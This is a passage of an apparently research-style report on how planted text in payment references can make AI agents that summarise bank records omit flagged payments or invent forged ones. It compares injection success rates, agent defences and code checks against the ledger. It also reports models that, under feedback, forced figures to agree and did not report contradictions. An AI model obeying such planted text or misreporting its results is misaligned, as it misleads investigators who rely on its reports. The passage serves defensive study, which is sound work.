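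| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their added protections against injection. An older model, Opus 4.8, replaced Fable 5.1 in about 23% of its runs because a safety filter flagged the content, but this made almost no difference to the success rate.

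Most of Fable 5.1's failures occurred when it was operating a computer through its screen. In ordinary tool use, the setting closest to an agent that queries a ledger, its failure rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts.

Such an agent may still write false reports despite that zero. The scenarios test for irreversible harm, such as stolen data or unwanted payments, but an agent can suppress a flag without taking any action. Anthropic also measures only whether a model follows a planted instruction. Choi and colleagues' forged records contained no instructions, yet they worked about half the time on a model that resisted almost every planted instruction.

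According to figures OpenAI published in October, GPT-6 Sol failed to resist 0.01% of direct attacks, which come from the user, and 2.87% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). This difference is another reason not to apply *FinVault*'s results to planted text. The figures cannot be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different tests.

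Even scores for the same model can differ greatly between documents. In June, Anthropic reported that attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.41% of the time in a coding test, according to Digital Applied (2026). The September document gives 9.70% for Fable 5 without special protections and 2.42% with them. Both tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so something else about the test must have changed. A bank that compared June's 0.41% for Fable 5 with September's 9.26% for Fable 5.1 would wrongly conclude that the newer model was more than twenty times worse, when it did slightly better than Fable 5 in the September test.

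A model's score also may not apply to a larger system built on it. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six cooperating agents, and planting text in tool outputs worked in 43% of attempts. One compromised agent in such a system can pass false information to the others, which may accept it because it comes from another agent in the same system.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on office work from the security company PromptArmor, includes a task in which an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. But the benchmark tests for consequences such as data theft and ransomware, not for omissions from a summary.

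### Many attempts at a low rate

At the 0.5% success rate calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, 200 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance is $1 - (1 - p)^n$ for $n$ attempts with success rate $p$.

Anthropic's coding test shows how far the results of real attacks can depart from this formula. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The results below are for models with thinking turned on and with probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The last column applies the formula to the second column.

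| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected share if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 (45%) | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 (28%) | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 (13%) | 16% |

The formula overestimates the risk here because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 1% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average rate is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. *FinVault* has the same pattern. Eight independent techniques that each worked 7.4% of the time would exploit about 46% of weaknesses, but the actual rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 21%.

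This is only partly reassuring, because a bank does not know in advance whether its agent is one of the easy targets. In the 11 scenarios where any attack on Opus 5 succeeded, about 1.4% of attempts worked.

The coding test also ranks the models differently. Fable 5.1 resisted the competition attacks better than Opus 5, but was about five times as vulnerable to the automated attacker. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better than both. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that the newest or most capable model is the safest for reading payment references.

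Attempts can also depend on one another, because an attacker who sees the agent's answers can learn from each failure and make later attempts more likely to work. A payer usually gets no such feedback, and a bank is likely to notice 200 payments with strange references. Anthropic describes its own test as deliberately generous to the attacker for similar reasons.

Suppose a fraudster puts the same sentence in a payment reference on each of 200 accounts that one agent reviews. If the sentence has a 0.5% success rate, the bank should expect one false report on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But attempts that use identical text on the same model will tend to succeed or fail together, so the bank may see no false reports for a long time and then get a large batch of them.

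### Errors without an attacker

Agents also make many mistakes without an attacker. In the summer of 2025, Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which tests whether leading models can close the books of a real business using a year of its data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* cites it as evidence that language models are not suited to accurate accounting. Lee's *AI In Accounting* concludes more mildly that firms should be cautious about giving them critical work. The models tested are now well over a year old.

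*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the errors in much more detail. The researchers gave six models invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from fictional businesses. The models had to write journal entries, cite the supporting documents for each one, and produce a balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 cases, the documents contradicted each other, and the right response was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. Ordinary code generated the cases, so the researchers knew the correct answer to each.

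Even the best model, GPT-5, got every figure in the balance sheet right in only 46% of the 480 consistent cases. The researchers also counted individual errors by another model, Gemini 3 Flash, in those cases:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong supporting documents | 3,890 |
| Missing entry | 1,033 |
| Extra entry | 584 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 202 |
| Wrong account | 85 |

Auditors call missing entries failures of completeness and extra entries failures of occurrence. Gemini left out about two entries per case and added about one. It may have taken some of the extra entries from the plausible but irrelevant documents in each bundle, rather than inventing them outright.

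A report can be badly incomplete and still add up. Grok 4.3 submitted only 40% of the expected entries, but its balance sheets were broadly consistent with the entries it did submit, so someone who checked only the totals could easily have missed the problem. DeepSeek Chat, by contrast, often added up its entries incorrectly. Its own balance sheet was correct in only 7% of cases, but when the researchers' code added up the same entries, the balance sheet was correct in 47%. Firms can avoid many such errors by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software.

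In a smaller set of 143 cases, 52% of Gemini's entries with the right account and amount still cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. The model seems to have had trouble choosing between similar documents.

The six models also failed to report that the documents conflicted in 270 of 1,380 attempts, or about 20%. Tumpati and colleagues then told three models whenever their balance sheet did not match their own entries. One round of this feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points, but it made Qwen 3 235B 17 points worse at identifying contradictions and Claude Haiku 4.5 52 points worse. Gemini's fall of 13 points could be due to chance. The feedback encouraged the models to make the figures agree even when they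 should have reported that the figures could not be reconciled.

A bank could cause the same problem by accident, with no attacker involved. If its software keeps sending a reconciliation back to the agent until the totals match, the agent may remove the difference instead of flagging it, without learning why the totals differ.

Tumpati and colleagues used clean text and fixed accounting policies, so real documents could be harder. But they ran GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, and several other models were small or cheap, so stronger models or settings might make fewer errors. The error rate also depends heavily on the task. Gemini's balance sheets were right 95% of the time at the easiest of five levels and 2% at the hardest. Summarising eight payments is much closer to the easiest level.

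DualEntry, which sells accounting software, has tested newer models on a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank reconciliation and the month-end close. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported a best score of 77.3% among 19 models. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 first, with 79.2%. Grok later took the lead, but no model reached 85% (DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026)).

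The company has an interest in these results because they support its argument that general-purpose models need accounting software around them. Each task is worth about one percentage point, so small differences between models mean little. The overall scores also do not distinguish between invented transactions, missing transactions and wrong answers about accounting rules.

### Telling an attack from an error

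A reader cannot prove from the report alone what made it false. The report on the eight payments, with T6 missing and an invented rent payment in its place, would look the same whether or not an attacker caused the errors. Models in the *FinBalance* test left out real entries and added extra ones even with no attacker present.

The report can still make one explanation more likely. Let $A$ mean that an attack made the report false, $E$ that an ordinary error did, and $r$ the particular false report. By Bayes' rule,

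$$\frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(E \mid r)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(E)} \times \frac{P(r \mid A)}{P(r \mid E)}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how often attacks and errors make reports false. The second compares how likely each is to produce this particular report.

The security company Check Point detected indirect prompt injections in nearly 1% of the prompts it observed by May 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Suppose, as a rough example, that 1% of a bank's reports involve text planted by an attacker, that 1% of those attacks succeed in making the report false, and that ordinary errors make 5% of reports false. A false report would then be 500 times as likely to come from an ordinary error as from an attack.

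An account holder under investigation is much more likely to be an attacker than the average customer. If it were certain that such a person had planted text, errors would be only five times as likely as attacks. If the text were a forged record that worked 49.1% of the time, as in the tests by Choi and colleagues, an attack would be about ten times as likely as an error. The bank would need to know a lot about the customer and the planted text to choose between these figures, and the report doesn't contain that information.

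The second fraction depends on the details of the report. An agent that drops one of the eight payments at random has a one in four chance of dropping a flagged one, so the absence of T6 makes an attack at most four times as likely as it was before. The invented rent payment could be stronger evidence, because a random error would rarely add a payment for exactly the missing amount. But the model could have produced the same report by mistakenly giving T6 the wrong record number and description.

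Comparing many reports helps somewhat. If 20 similar reports each left out one payment, about five of the missing payments would be flagged ones by chance. If all 20 were flagged, the omissions would clearly not be random, but they could still have happened without an attacker. A model might treat two similar payments to the same payee as duplicates and drop the second. It would then keep leaving out the kind of split payments that a monitoring system flags.

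An investigator then needs the text that the agent read. If the reference on T7 contains a request to leave out T6, someone clearly tried to manipulate the agent, though the omission could still be a coincidence. As with a suspicious memory entry, the investigator can rerun the task without that reference and see whether T6 reappears. This takes several runs with the reference and several without it, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

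## Which defences inside the agent work, and what do they cost?

Banks can't stop customers from typing into payment forms, so developers try to make the agent resist planted text. Choi and colleagues tested seven kinds of defence against the 108 data injections described earlier, using the same agent on GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | |
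| Input guard model | 50.0% | Text on its way to the model |
| Output guard model | 45.4% | The agent's actions |
| Planning before reading | 40.7% | The order of actions |
| Randomised field names | 28.7% | How the model reads a record |
| Separate models for trusted and untrusted data | 25.0% | The choice of actions |
| Data-flow tracking, ordinary | 23.1% | Actions and the final answer |
| Policy limits on tool calls | 22.2% | The agent's actions |
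| Data-flow tracking, strict | 0% | Actions and the final answer |

Each attack accounts for almost one percentage point, so the input guard model did worse than no defence by only one attack, and the defences between 22% and 25% differ by at most three. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any of these defences, so a test that used only planted instructions would have made them all look excellent.

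The last column matters because an agent can write a false report without taking any improper action. Choi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it corrupted either an action or the final answer, and they give no separate rates. A low figure in the table may therefore be better evidence about payments than about summaries.

### Training and guard models

*SecPO* (2026) is a method for training models to ignore planted instructions. It puts untrusted text in a separate type of message and assumes that the agent can distinguish trusted inputs from untrusted ones. Its examples of inputs are whole items, such as an email from a friend or a file of unknown origin.

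Payment records mix trusted and untrusted data, because the bank's amounts and the payer's references arrive in the same tool response. The training teaches the model to ignore instructions in that response, but it doesn't teach the model which words came from the bank, so the model can still count a forged payment. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the training to separate trusted from untrusted data, but they did not test this.

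An input guard model screens text before the agent's model reads it. Llama Prompt Guard 2, the one tested, caught 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 data injections. A forged payment looks like ordinary bank data, which is also why the attack on Bunq got past the bank's filters.

The output guard model, AlignmentCheck, tests whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request, which they usually do in a data injection. It approved 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. Only one of those 14 warnings identified the planted data as the problem, so the other 13 would have misdirected the reviewer.

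*FinVault* also tested guard models on its attacks and on 107 legitimate requests. The last column below shows how many false alarms each model's false-alarm rate would produce in 10,000 legitimate requests.

| Guard model | Attacks detected | Legitimate requests flagged | False alarms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% | 2,991 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% | 4,393 |
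| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% | 1,215 |

Suppose 100 attacks arrive among those 10,000 legitimate requests. LLaMA Guard 4 would catch about 61 of them and raise 2,991 false alarms, so about one alarm in fifty would signal a real attack. The test included only 107 legitimate requests, so the true number of false alarms could plausibly be from 2,200 to 3,900.

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks, so it performed worse than random flagging. Both LLaMA models sort text into 14 general safety categories, including "specialized advice", which may be why they flagged ordinary financial requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had a policy written for financial risks but still missed nearly four-fifths of the attacks.

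*FinVault* recommends LLaMA Guard 4 as the most practical of the three. That recommendation is hard to accept if the model is used to block requests, because it would stop three in ten legitimate ones. The detection rates, like *FinVault*'s attack rates, may not apply to text in a payment reference. None of the three models checks whether the finished report is true.

Another option is to rewrite the planted text. *AttriGuard* (2026) includes a prompt that turns commands into neutral descriptions, so "leave out T6" becomes a statement that the text mentions leaving out T6. The prompt also forbids changing numbers, dates or identifiers. That is sensible for financial data, but a forged payment would still get through with its amount unchanged.

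### Fixed plans and limits on tools

In a plan-first design, the agent decides on its steps from the analyst's request before it reads any records, so planted text cannot add a step, such as sending money. But an agent summarising eight payments plans to fetch them, add up the amounts and list the flags, and it can follow that plan with a forged ninth payment included. IsolateGPT, the plan-first system in the test, let through 40.7% of the data injections. Choi and colleagues suspect that even this small improvement came from closer attention to the structure of tool responses, not from the plan.

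A stricter arrangement uses two models. The main model chooses the tools and never sees untrusted text, while a second model without tools reads that text and stores its answers as variables. Choi and colleagues tested this using a system called CaMeL with its data-flow rules switched off, and the attack success rate fell to 25.0%. In the successful attacks, forged delimiters caused the second model to extract the wrong values, which the main model then used.

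Policy limits restrict which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. For example, a rule could allow payments only to approved payees, even if the model misreads a record. Progent, the system in the test, cut the attack success rate to 22.2%. The agent still completed 81.4% of benign tasks (those with no attack), compared with 86.5% when undefended, which is a good tradeoff for an agent that moves money.

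These rules do less for an agent that writes summaries, because they apply to tool calls and writing a summary doesn't normally involve one. Closing an alert is usually a tool call, so a bank could write a rule that stops the agent from closing any alert with an unreviewed flag, whatever the summary contains.

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done, such as whether it has looked up a recipient in a directory. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that planted text can corrupt the history that such rules rely on. The planted text reversed the outcome in 99% of cases even when the rules accepted information only from tool messages, because it was itself a forged tool result. The proposed fix is to trust a value only if it answers a lookup that the agent made.

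That rule should catch the forged sanctions check described earlier, because the agent never sent a sanctions query. It would not catch the forged ninth payment, since the reference on T7 arrives inside a genuine response to a ledger query that the agent did send.

### Random field names and stripped characters

Randomising field names makes the format of a record hard to imitate. The software adds an unpredictable six-character code to each name, so "amount" might become "amount_k4m8q1", and an extra instruction tells the model to trust only fields with the right code. Someone who typed a payment reference weeks earlier cannot know the code.

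This defence worked very well on models tested without an agent, cutting the attack success rate on JSON data from 31.3–43.3% to 0.0–3.0%. Without an attack, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for four of the six models, but fell by about seven points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about five for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, 28.7% of attacks on the complete agent still succeeded. As in the earlier pattern, the attacker added a fake transaction to a list that the agent totals. This is the most important result here for financial reports.

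Suppose the reference on T7 contains the forged rent payment of €9,700. If the analyst asks who received T6, the model looks for a payee field with the right code and ignores the forged one. If the analyst asks for the total, the model adds every amount it finds, with or without the code, and reports €39,700 instead of €30,000.

Randomised names therefore protect questions about single fields much better than questions about totals. Choi and colleagues don't say how many of the attacks that still succeeded involved totals. The defence does little harm to ordinary work, since the agent completed 83.3% of benign tasks with it. However, a bank should not rely on it for account summaries.

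A simple remedy for wrong totals is to have the query tool calculate them, since the reference on T7 does not affect ordinary software's calculations. The agent would then only have to copy the figure. It might still list the forged payment, but the list would not match the total.

The software could also strip quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. On isolated models, this cut the attack success rate on JSON to 0.0–3.0%, about the same as randomisation. But accuracy without an attack fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. The filter has to remove many kinds of symbol, which damages legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths.

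Choi and colleagues consider stripping special characters impractical, and they did not test it on the complete agent. It might do less damage to payment references, which rarely contain web addresses, than to invoices and uploaded documents. It would also not stop attacks written in plain words, such as a reference that calls T6 a routine instalment.

### Labels that follow the data

Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its origin and passes that label on to anything derived from it. Rules determine where data with each label may go. The software keeps the labels outside the text, so a payer can't forge one by typing it.

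The ordinary version of CaMeL's tracking let 23.1% of attacks through, barely better than CaMeL's two-model design alone. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. When the second model extracted a value from a tool response, the software dropped the value's label, so untrusted data could pass the rules as trusted. The 23.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of the design, and it is unclear how much lower the rate would be with the bug fixed.

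CaMeL's strict version also tracks implicit flows, in which untrusted data affects a result without being copied into it. These matter a great deal for suppressed flags. If the agent's program leaves out any payment that a note describes as cleared, the note affects what is missing from the report, even though nothing from the note appears in it. Tracking only copied data would not detect this.

Strict tracking stopped all 108 data injections. This is stronger evidence than a guard model's score, because the protection relies on enforced rules rather than a model's judgment. The protection still depends on someone labelling every source correctly and writing a complete set of rules. Choi and colleagues also had to extend CaMeL's rules to cover the final answer, so a bank that used the original rules could not expect the same protection for its reports.

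The defence reduced the share of benign tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. In a test with 96 tasks, the agent completed 48 fewer, while the defence prevented 53 attacks that would have succeeded. The drop might be even larger in compliance work, because an investigator often needs to know what the payer wrote.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines strict labels with a fixed plan. Its planner runs once per request, before any tool does, and writes the whole plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Ordinary code then checks where each value would go and rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted data. Nothing the tools return goes back to the planner. If the agent saves a result, its label is saved too, so a customer's claim from March would still be untrusted in June.

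SPA treats text shown to the user differently from tool calls. If an item in that text breaks the display rules, SPA replaces it with a redaction mark and delivers the rest. This suits reports because an analyst who sees the mark knows that something is missing.

Deciding what to redact is difficult because SPA gives each variable a single label. A model's summary of all eight payments would therefore be as untrusted as the reference on T7. The bank must either bar untrusted text from reports and lose the whole summary, or allow it and accept that the forged payment can appear. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields in future, which would keep the bank's own amounts trusted.

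In a test of SPA on *AgentDojo* with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, turning on the labels reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to 0% but also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about 53% of plans, mostly because the plans passed tool output to actions that required trusted data. All the attacks were planted instructions, so the 0% doesn't show that SPA can stop a forged record.

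The labels seemed to reduce task completion much less in banking, where the agent completed only one fewer of the 16 tasks. But the benchmark's scoring is unreliable there. In another version of SPA, the agent passed five banking tasks without doing any work, because the starting state already satisfied the checks. A defence that blocks every action would pass those tasks too.

Strict tracking is so burdensome partly because of label creep, in which restrictions spread because everything derived from a value with a restrictive label gets that label too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of agents that shared a task. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly than when they passed data through a coordinator, because the coordinator picked up the labels of all the data it handled.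 Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also limited the spread.

A bank could apply this by having one agent read payment references and another handle amounts and flags. But Gregory and colleagues found that no arrangement stopped the spread completely. Their simulation used no language models and counted labelled tool calls, so it can't show how many real tasks would fail.

Another approach removes unneeded labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. In its tests, this removed more label creep than seven other methods and let no attack call through. *GIF* (2026) makes similar estimates for individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A second model uses these estimates to allow or deny the agent's actions.

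Both methods judge actions, but their estimates might also help check reports. If the total of €39,700 depended on the characters in a payment reference, something would be wrong. The estimates would help less with prose, because a reference can legitimately influence what the agent writes about a payment's purpose.

### Withholding free text

The most direct way to stop a payment reference from misleading a model is to withhold it. An agent needs only record numbers, amounts and flags to total the eight payments and list the flagged ones. If the query left out the references, neither a request to omit T6 nor a forged record in the reference on T7 would reach the model. This protects the text of the report as well as the agent's actions. It may also reduce ordinary mistakes, since models in the earlier tests on tool outputs were more accurate when they received only the relevant parts.

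*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) uses a language model to identify the fields a task needs. Before a tool call, the model generates a description of the expected data, including its format and limits. A model then extracts only that data from the response and discards the rest.

This should remove most planted instructions, because a sentence does not fit in a field meant for an amount, but it would let a forged amount through. The extraction model could also misread a forged record, as CaMeL's second model did. Using ordinary code to enforce a fixed list of fields avoids that risk but is less flexible.

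Payee names can also be a risk because outsiders write some of them, but a review of who received the money has to include them. The bank could replace each name with an account identifier while the agent compares payments, then use ordinary code to restore the names in the finished report.

Some tasks can't be done without the reference. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read untrusted text in a temporary branch, which works like a separate conversation. Before the branch opens, the main agent sets the form of the answer, which can be a yes or no, a number within set limits or a choice from a fixed list, but not free text. The software then discards the branch, so the main agent never sees the planted text.

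For T6, the branch might read the reference and choose from "rent", "instalment", "invoice" and "other". It could not pass on a record of a ninth payment or an order to leave out T6. The analyst would lose the payer's exact words unless ordinary code copied them into the report beside the agent's summary.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two sets of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The agents completed 64.2–76.7% of tasks in a general security benchmark and 87–91% in a set of 20 corporate scenarios. On the corporate scenarios, similar agents with permissive rules completed 90.0–92.5%, but 30.0–39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. The protection therefore reduced task completion only slightly there, far less than strict tracking did in the tests by Choi and colleagues, although the tasks were different.

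The branches explain much of the difference. One model completed only 56.5% of the corporate tasks without them, and 35.0% without suggestions for how to proceed after a blocked action. Attacks still failed in both cases, so these features mainly helped the agent complete tasks.

The tests checked the messages that the agents sent and changes to stored data, but not whether a summary was true. APPA's rule for replies to the user also concerns who may receive the information. Kravchenko and colleagues say that a compromised branch can return a false value as long as it is one of the allowed ones. For example, a branch misled by the reference on T6 can still choose "instalment".

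## How can a report be checked against the ledger without trusting the model?

A bank can use ordinary code to compare a finished report with the ledger. The code treats the reference on T7 as a string of characters, so no wording in it can make the code skip T6. The check finds the same mismatch whether planted text, a false memory or a copying mistake caused it. Because the check doesn't restrict what the agent reads, it also avoids the large loss of completed tasks that Girrens and Wang measured with strict data-flow tracking.

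### The algorithm

The check starts from a request in a fixed form, such as the outgoing payments from one account between two dates.

1. Code fetches the full set of records $S$ from the ledger and the flagged set $F$ from the monitoring system. The agent does not write either query.
2. The model writes its report. Every payment in it must have a record number, an amount, a date, the payee's account and a flag status.
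3. Code looks up each record number in $S$, rejects any number that appears twice, and confirms that every record in $F$ is in the report. It then compares the other fields with the ledger.
4. Code calculates the count and all totals from $S$, and these replace any figures the model wrote.
5. If anything fails to match, code blocks the report and sends it to a person with a list of the differences.

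A report passes only if

$$R \subseteq S, \qquad F \subseteq R, \qquad a_R(x) = a_S(x) \text{ for every } x \in R,$$

and the dates, payees and statuses match in the same way. The first condition tests occurrence and the second tests completeness. If the report claims to list every payment, the code should require $R = S$. The test for repeated numbers is separate because a set does not record how often an item appears.

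The code has to look up record numbers in $S$, not in the whole ledger. Otherwise an invented payment could pass the check if the model gave it the number of a real payment from another customer's account.

The check also has to cover every way a report can take effect. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent in actual use where every order must pass a check in ordinary code, whether a user, a fixed rule or the agent itself proposed it. If an analyst, a nightly job and another agent can all close an alert, the alert system itself has to keep the alert open until the ledger check has passed.

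### Checking the false report

The false report leaves out T6 and includes $X$, an invented rent payment of €9,700. The code's findings depend on which record number the model gives $X$.

| Check | $X$ numbered T9 | $X$ numbered T7 | $X$ numbered T6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items | pass | pass | pass |
| Total of €30,000 | pass | pass | pass |
| Every number is in $S$ | **fail** | pass | pass |
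| No number appears twice | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Every flagged record is present | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| Amounts match | no record to compare | **fail** | pass |
| Flag statuses match | no record to compare | pass | **fail** |

The count and the total are correct in all three versions, so checking them doesn't reveal the error. Given the number T9, the code detects both that the ledger query returned no T9 and that the report has no T6.

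Two items in the report have the number T7, which refers to a single €600 payment. A programmer could easily miss the duplicate by storing the items in a table indexed by record number, because the second T7 would overwrite the first.

The last version is the most dangerous because a bank that compared only record numbers and amounts would pass it. All eight record numbers are correct, and $X$ has the same amount as the payment it replaces. The status check fails the report because T6 has a flag in the monitoring system and $X$ has none.

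Suppose the model also gives $X$ a flag. The payee's account would still differ from T6's, because T6 went to the same payee as T3 and the invented rent did not. If the model copies the payee's account too, $X$ is T6 with the word "rent" attached. The analyst then sees both flagged payments to the same payee, and only the description is left to dispute.

A forged ninth record, as in the attacks by Choi and colleagues, is much easier to catch. The model might report nine payments totalling €39,700, but the ledger query returns eight records, one with a strange reference.

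### Trials of similar checks

No published trial seems to measure this whole design on payment records. In the closest one, *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a rule that lets an agent finish a task only after code has verified its answer. The code checks that every required part of the answer is present and cites a successful tool result for the right entity and dates, then recalculates each value from the cited data.

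Liu took 36 made-up tasks, such as lookups, sums and comparisons over time, and introduced eight kinds of fault into each. Several of these faults resemble the errors in the false report, including a missing part, an altered value and a citation of a nonexistent tool result.

| Who decides whether the answer is finished | Faulty cases approved | Correct cases not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stopping check | 252 of 288 | 0 of 36 |
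| Language model that reads the full record | 56 of 288 | 18 of 36 |
| Liu's code | 0 of 288 | 0 of 36 |

Liu designed the faults around obligations that the code was built to check, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The results from switching off one check at a time are more useful. All 36 incomplete answers got through without the test for required parts, and all 36 altered values got through without the recalculation. Neither check caught the faults the other was designed to catch, which supports keeping the search for missing flags separate from the comparison of amounts.

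Liu also let agents continue after a failed check. The agents fetched missing evidence in 18 of 66 runs that started from an incomplete answer, and 17 of those 18 runs ended with a supported answer. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Tumpati and colleagues that feedback made models worse at reporting contradictions. The difference may be that Liu's agents could look for more evidence, while Tumpati's models were told only that their figures disagreed. A bank could reasonably allow one retry when a record number is missing, but it should keep the first version, because a report that leaves out a flagged payment may be the only sign that someone planted text.

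A second trial shows why code has to fetch $F$. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents in which one model reads a request and lists its requirements for the others. Code then checks the final decision against that list. In the main test, which used the small model Qwen3-8B, the code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model given the same information caught 59.0%.

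The code missed the rest because the list was wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no bad decisions got through. When they planted one line of text before the model wrote its list, the share of runs that ended in a bad decision rose from 14.6% to 37.5%. For another small model, gemma-4-12b, the share rose from 16.7% to 97.2%. A bank would have the same weakness if it asked a model to list the flagged payments and then checked the report against that list.

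*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts money-laundering narratives and uses a "Compliance Validation Agent" to compare their amounts, dates and customer identities with the original parsed data and with what other agents inferred. The paper is directly relevant to financial reports, but its evidence is weaker because the designers are describing their own system. Comparing a narrative with another agent's inferences also doesn't check it against the ledger, since both could repeat the same false payment.

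### Letting code print the facts

In a stronger design, the model never writes the list of payments. Code prints the flagged records and the totals directly from the ledger and the monitoring system, and the model adds only commentary. For the eight payments, the printed part might look like this:

| Record | Payee | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | Payee A | €9,400 | Flagged, not reviewed |
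| T6 | Payee A | €9,700 | Flagged, not reviewed |
| Total to payee A | | €19,100 | |

Code builds this table from $S$ and $F$, so the model cannot remove T6 from it or add a rent payment to it. Code still has to fetch those records, but it does not need to compare the table with them. The commentary still needs checking.

Having code choose the rows, as well as print them, matters. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two arrangements on reports about brain scans. In one, a language model picked the findings and code printed them. In the other, code determined the findings, their numbers and how strongly the report could word them, and the model wrote only the connecting text. The study measured how much the numbers overlapped across reports generated repeatedly from the same results.

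The overlap was 61.1% when the model picked the findings and 98.5% when code picked them. If a bank let an agent choose which flagged payments to put in a table, the table could therefore omit T6 even if everything in it was accurate.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether reports of clinical trials reversed a result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. With the findings fixed by code, none of the 116 reports that stated a clear direction reversed it. The other methods reversed 5.6–14.3%, and the rate was highest when the model picked findings for code to print. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed design because its direction came from a label that was already correct, although a flag in a monitoring system is also a label that exists before the agent starts work.

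The stricter design was also faster. It took a median of 77 seconds to produce a brain-scan report, compared with 112 seconds when the model wrote freely. When a model wrote, checked and rewrote the report, it took 295 seconds and produced the least consistent numbers.

In one example from this work, an analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 remained after the researchers adjusted for body mass index. A report with only the first number would be accurate but badly misleading, so the code always prints both. A bank could likewise have its code always print T3 and T6 together with their total, because neither payment looks very suspicious alone.

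Text printed by code can also be wrong. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, used one template to explain two kinds of alert. Some alerts were based on particular payments and others on a general indicator. For the second kind, the template printed that the alert was based on "0 related payment(s)", followed by an empty list. In a document meant for a regulator, this implied evidence that did not exist. The developers fixed it by writing separate text for each kind. An error like this repeats in every report until someone notices, but a programmer can reproduce it and fix it once.

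The printed table should probably include the payer's own words, because an investigator may need them and hiding them would suppress evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating computer intrusions, recommends that the code escape such text so that it cannot change the report's layout, but does not test this step. For T7, the analyst would see the request to leave out T6 printed as an ordinary payment reference.

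### Numbers and references in the commentary

The commentary may still contain figures, such as "T6 was €970". The model can instead write a placeholder for the amount field of T6, and code can insert the value. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on summaries of basketball games. More than 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right field.

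They also tried letting the model write ordinary numbers and having code search the data for matching values afterwards. This found the right field only 35–46% of the time, because the same number often appears in several places. T5 and T8 are both €2,400, so a search for that amount cannot show which payment a sentence describes. The model therefore has to include the record reference when it writes the number.

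In a study with 60 people, those who could use placeholders to see the source of each number took 20% less time to check a summary but found no more errors. For a bank, the main benefit of placeholders is that software can do the checking.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal (Solatorio, 2025), describes a way to check numbers that the model writes itself. The model links each number to a stored record, and the software that displays the report compares the two. A number that matches its record gets a "verified" mark, and a number with no linked record gets none. The display software adds the mark, so planted text cannot fake it by including a tick or the word "verified". A bank could also block any report that contains an unmarked number.

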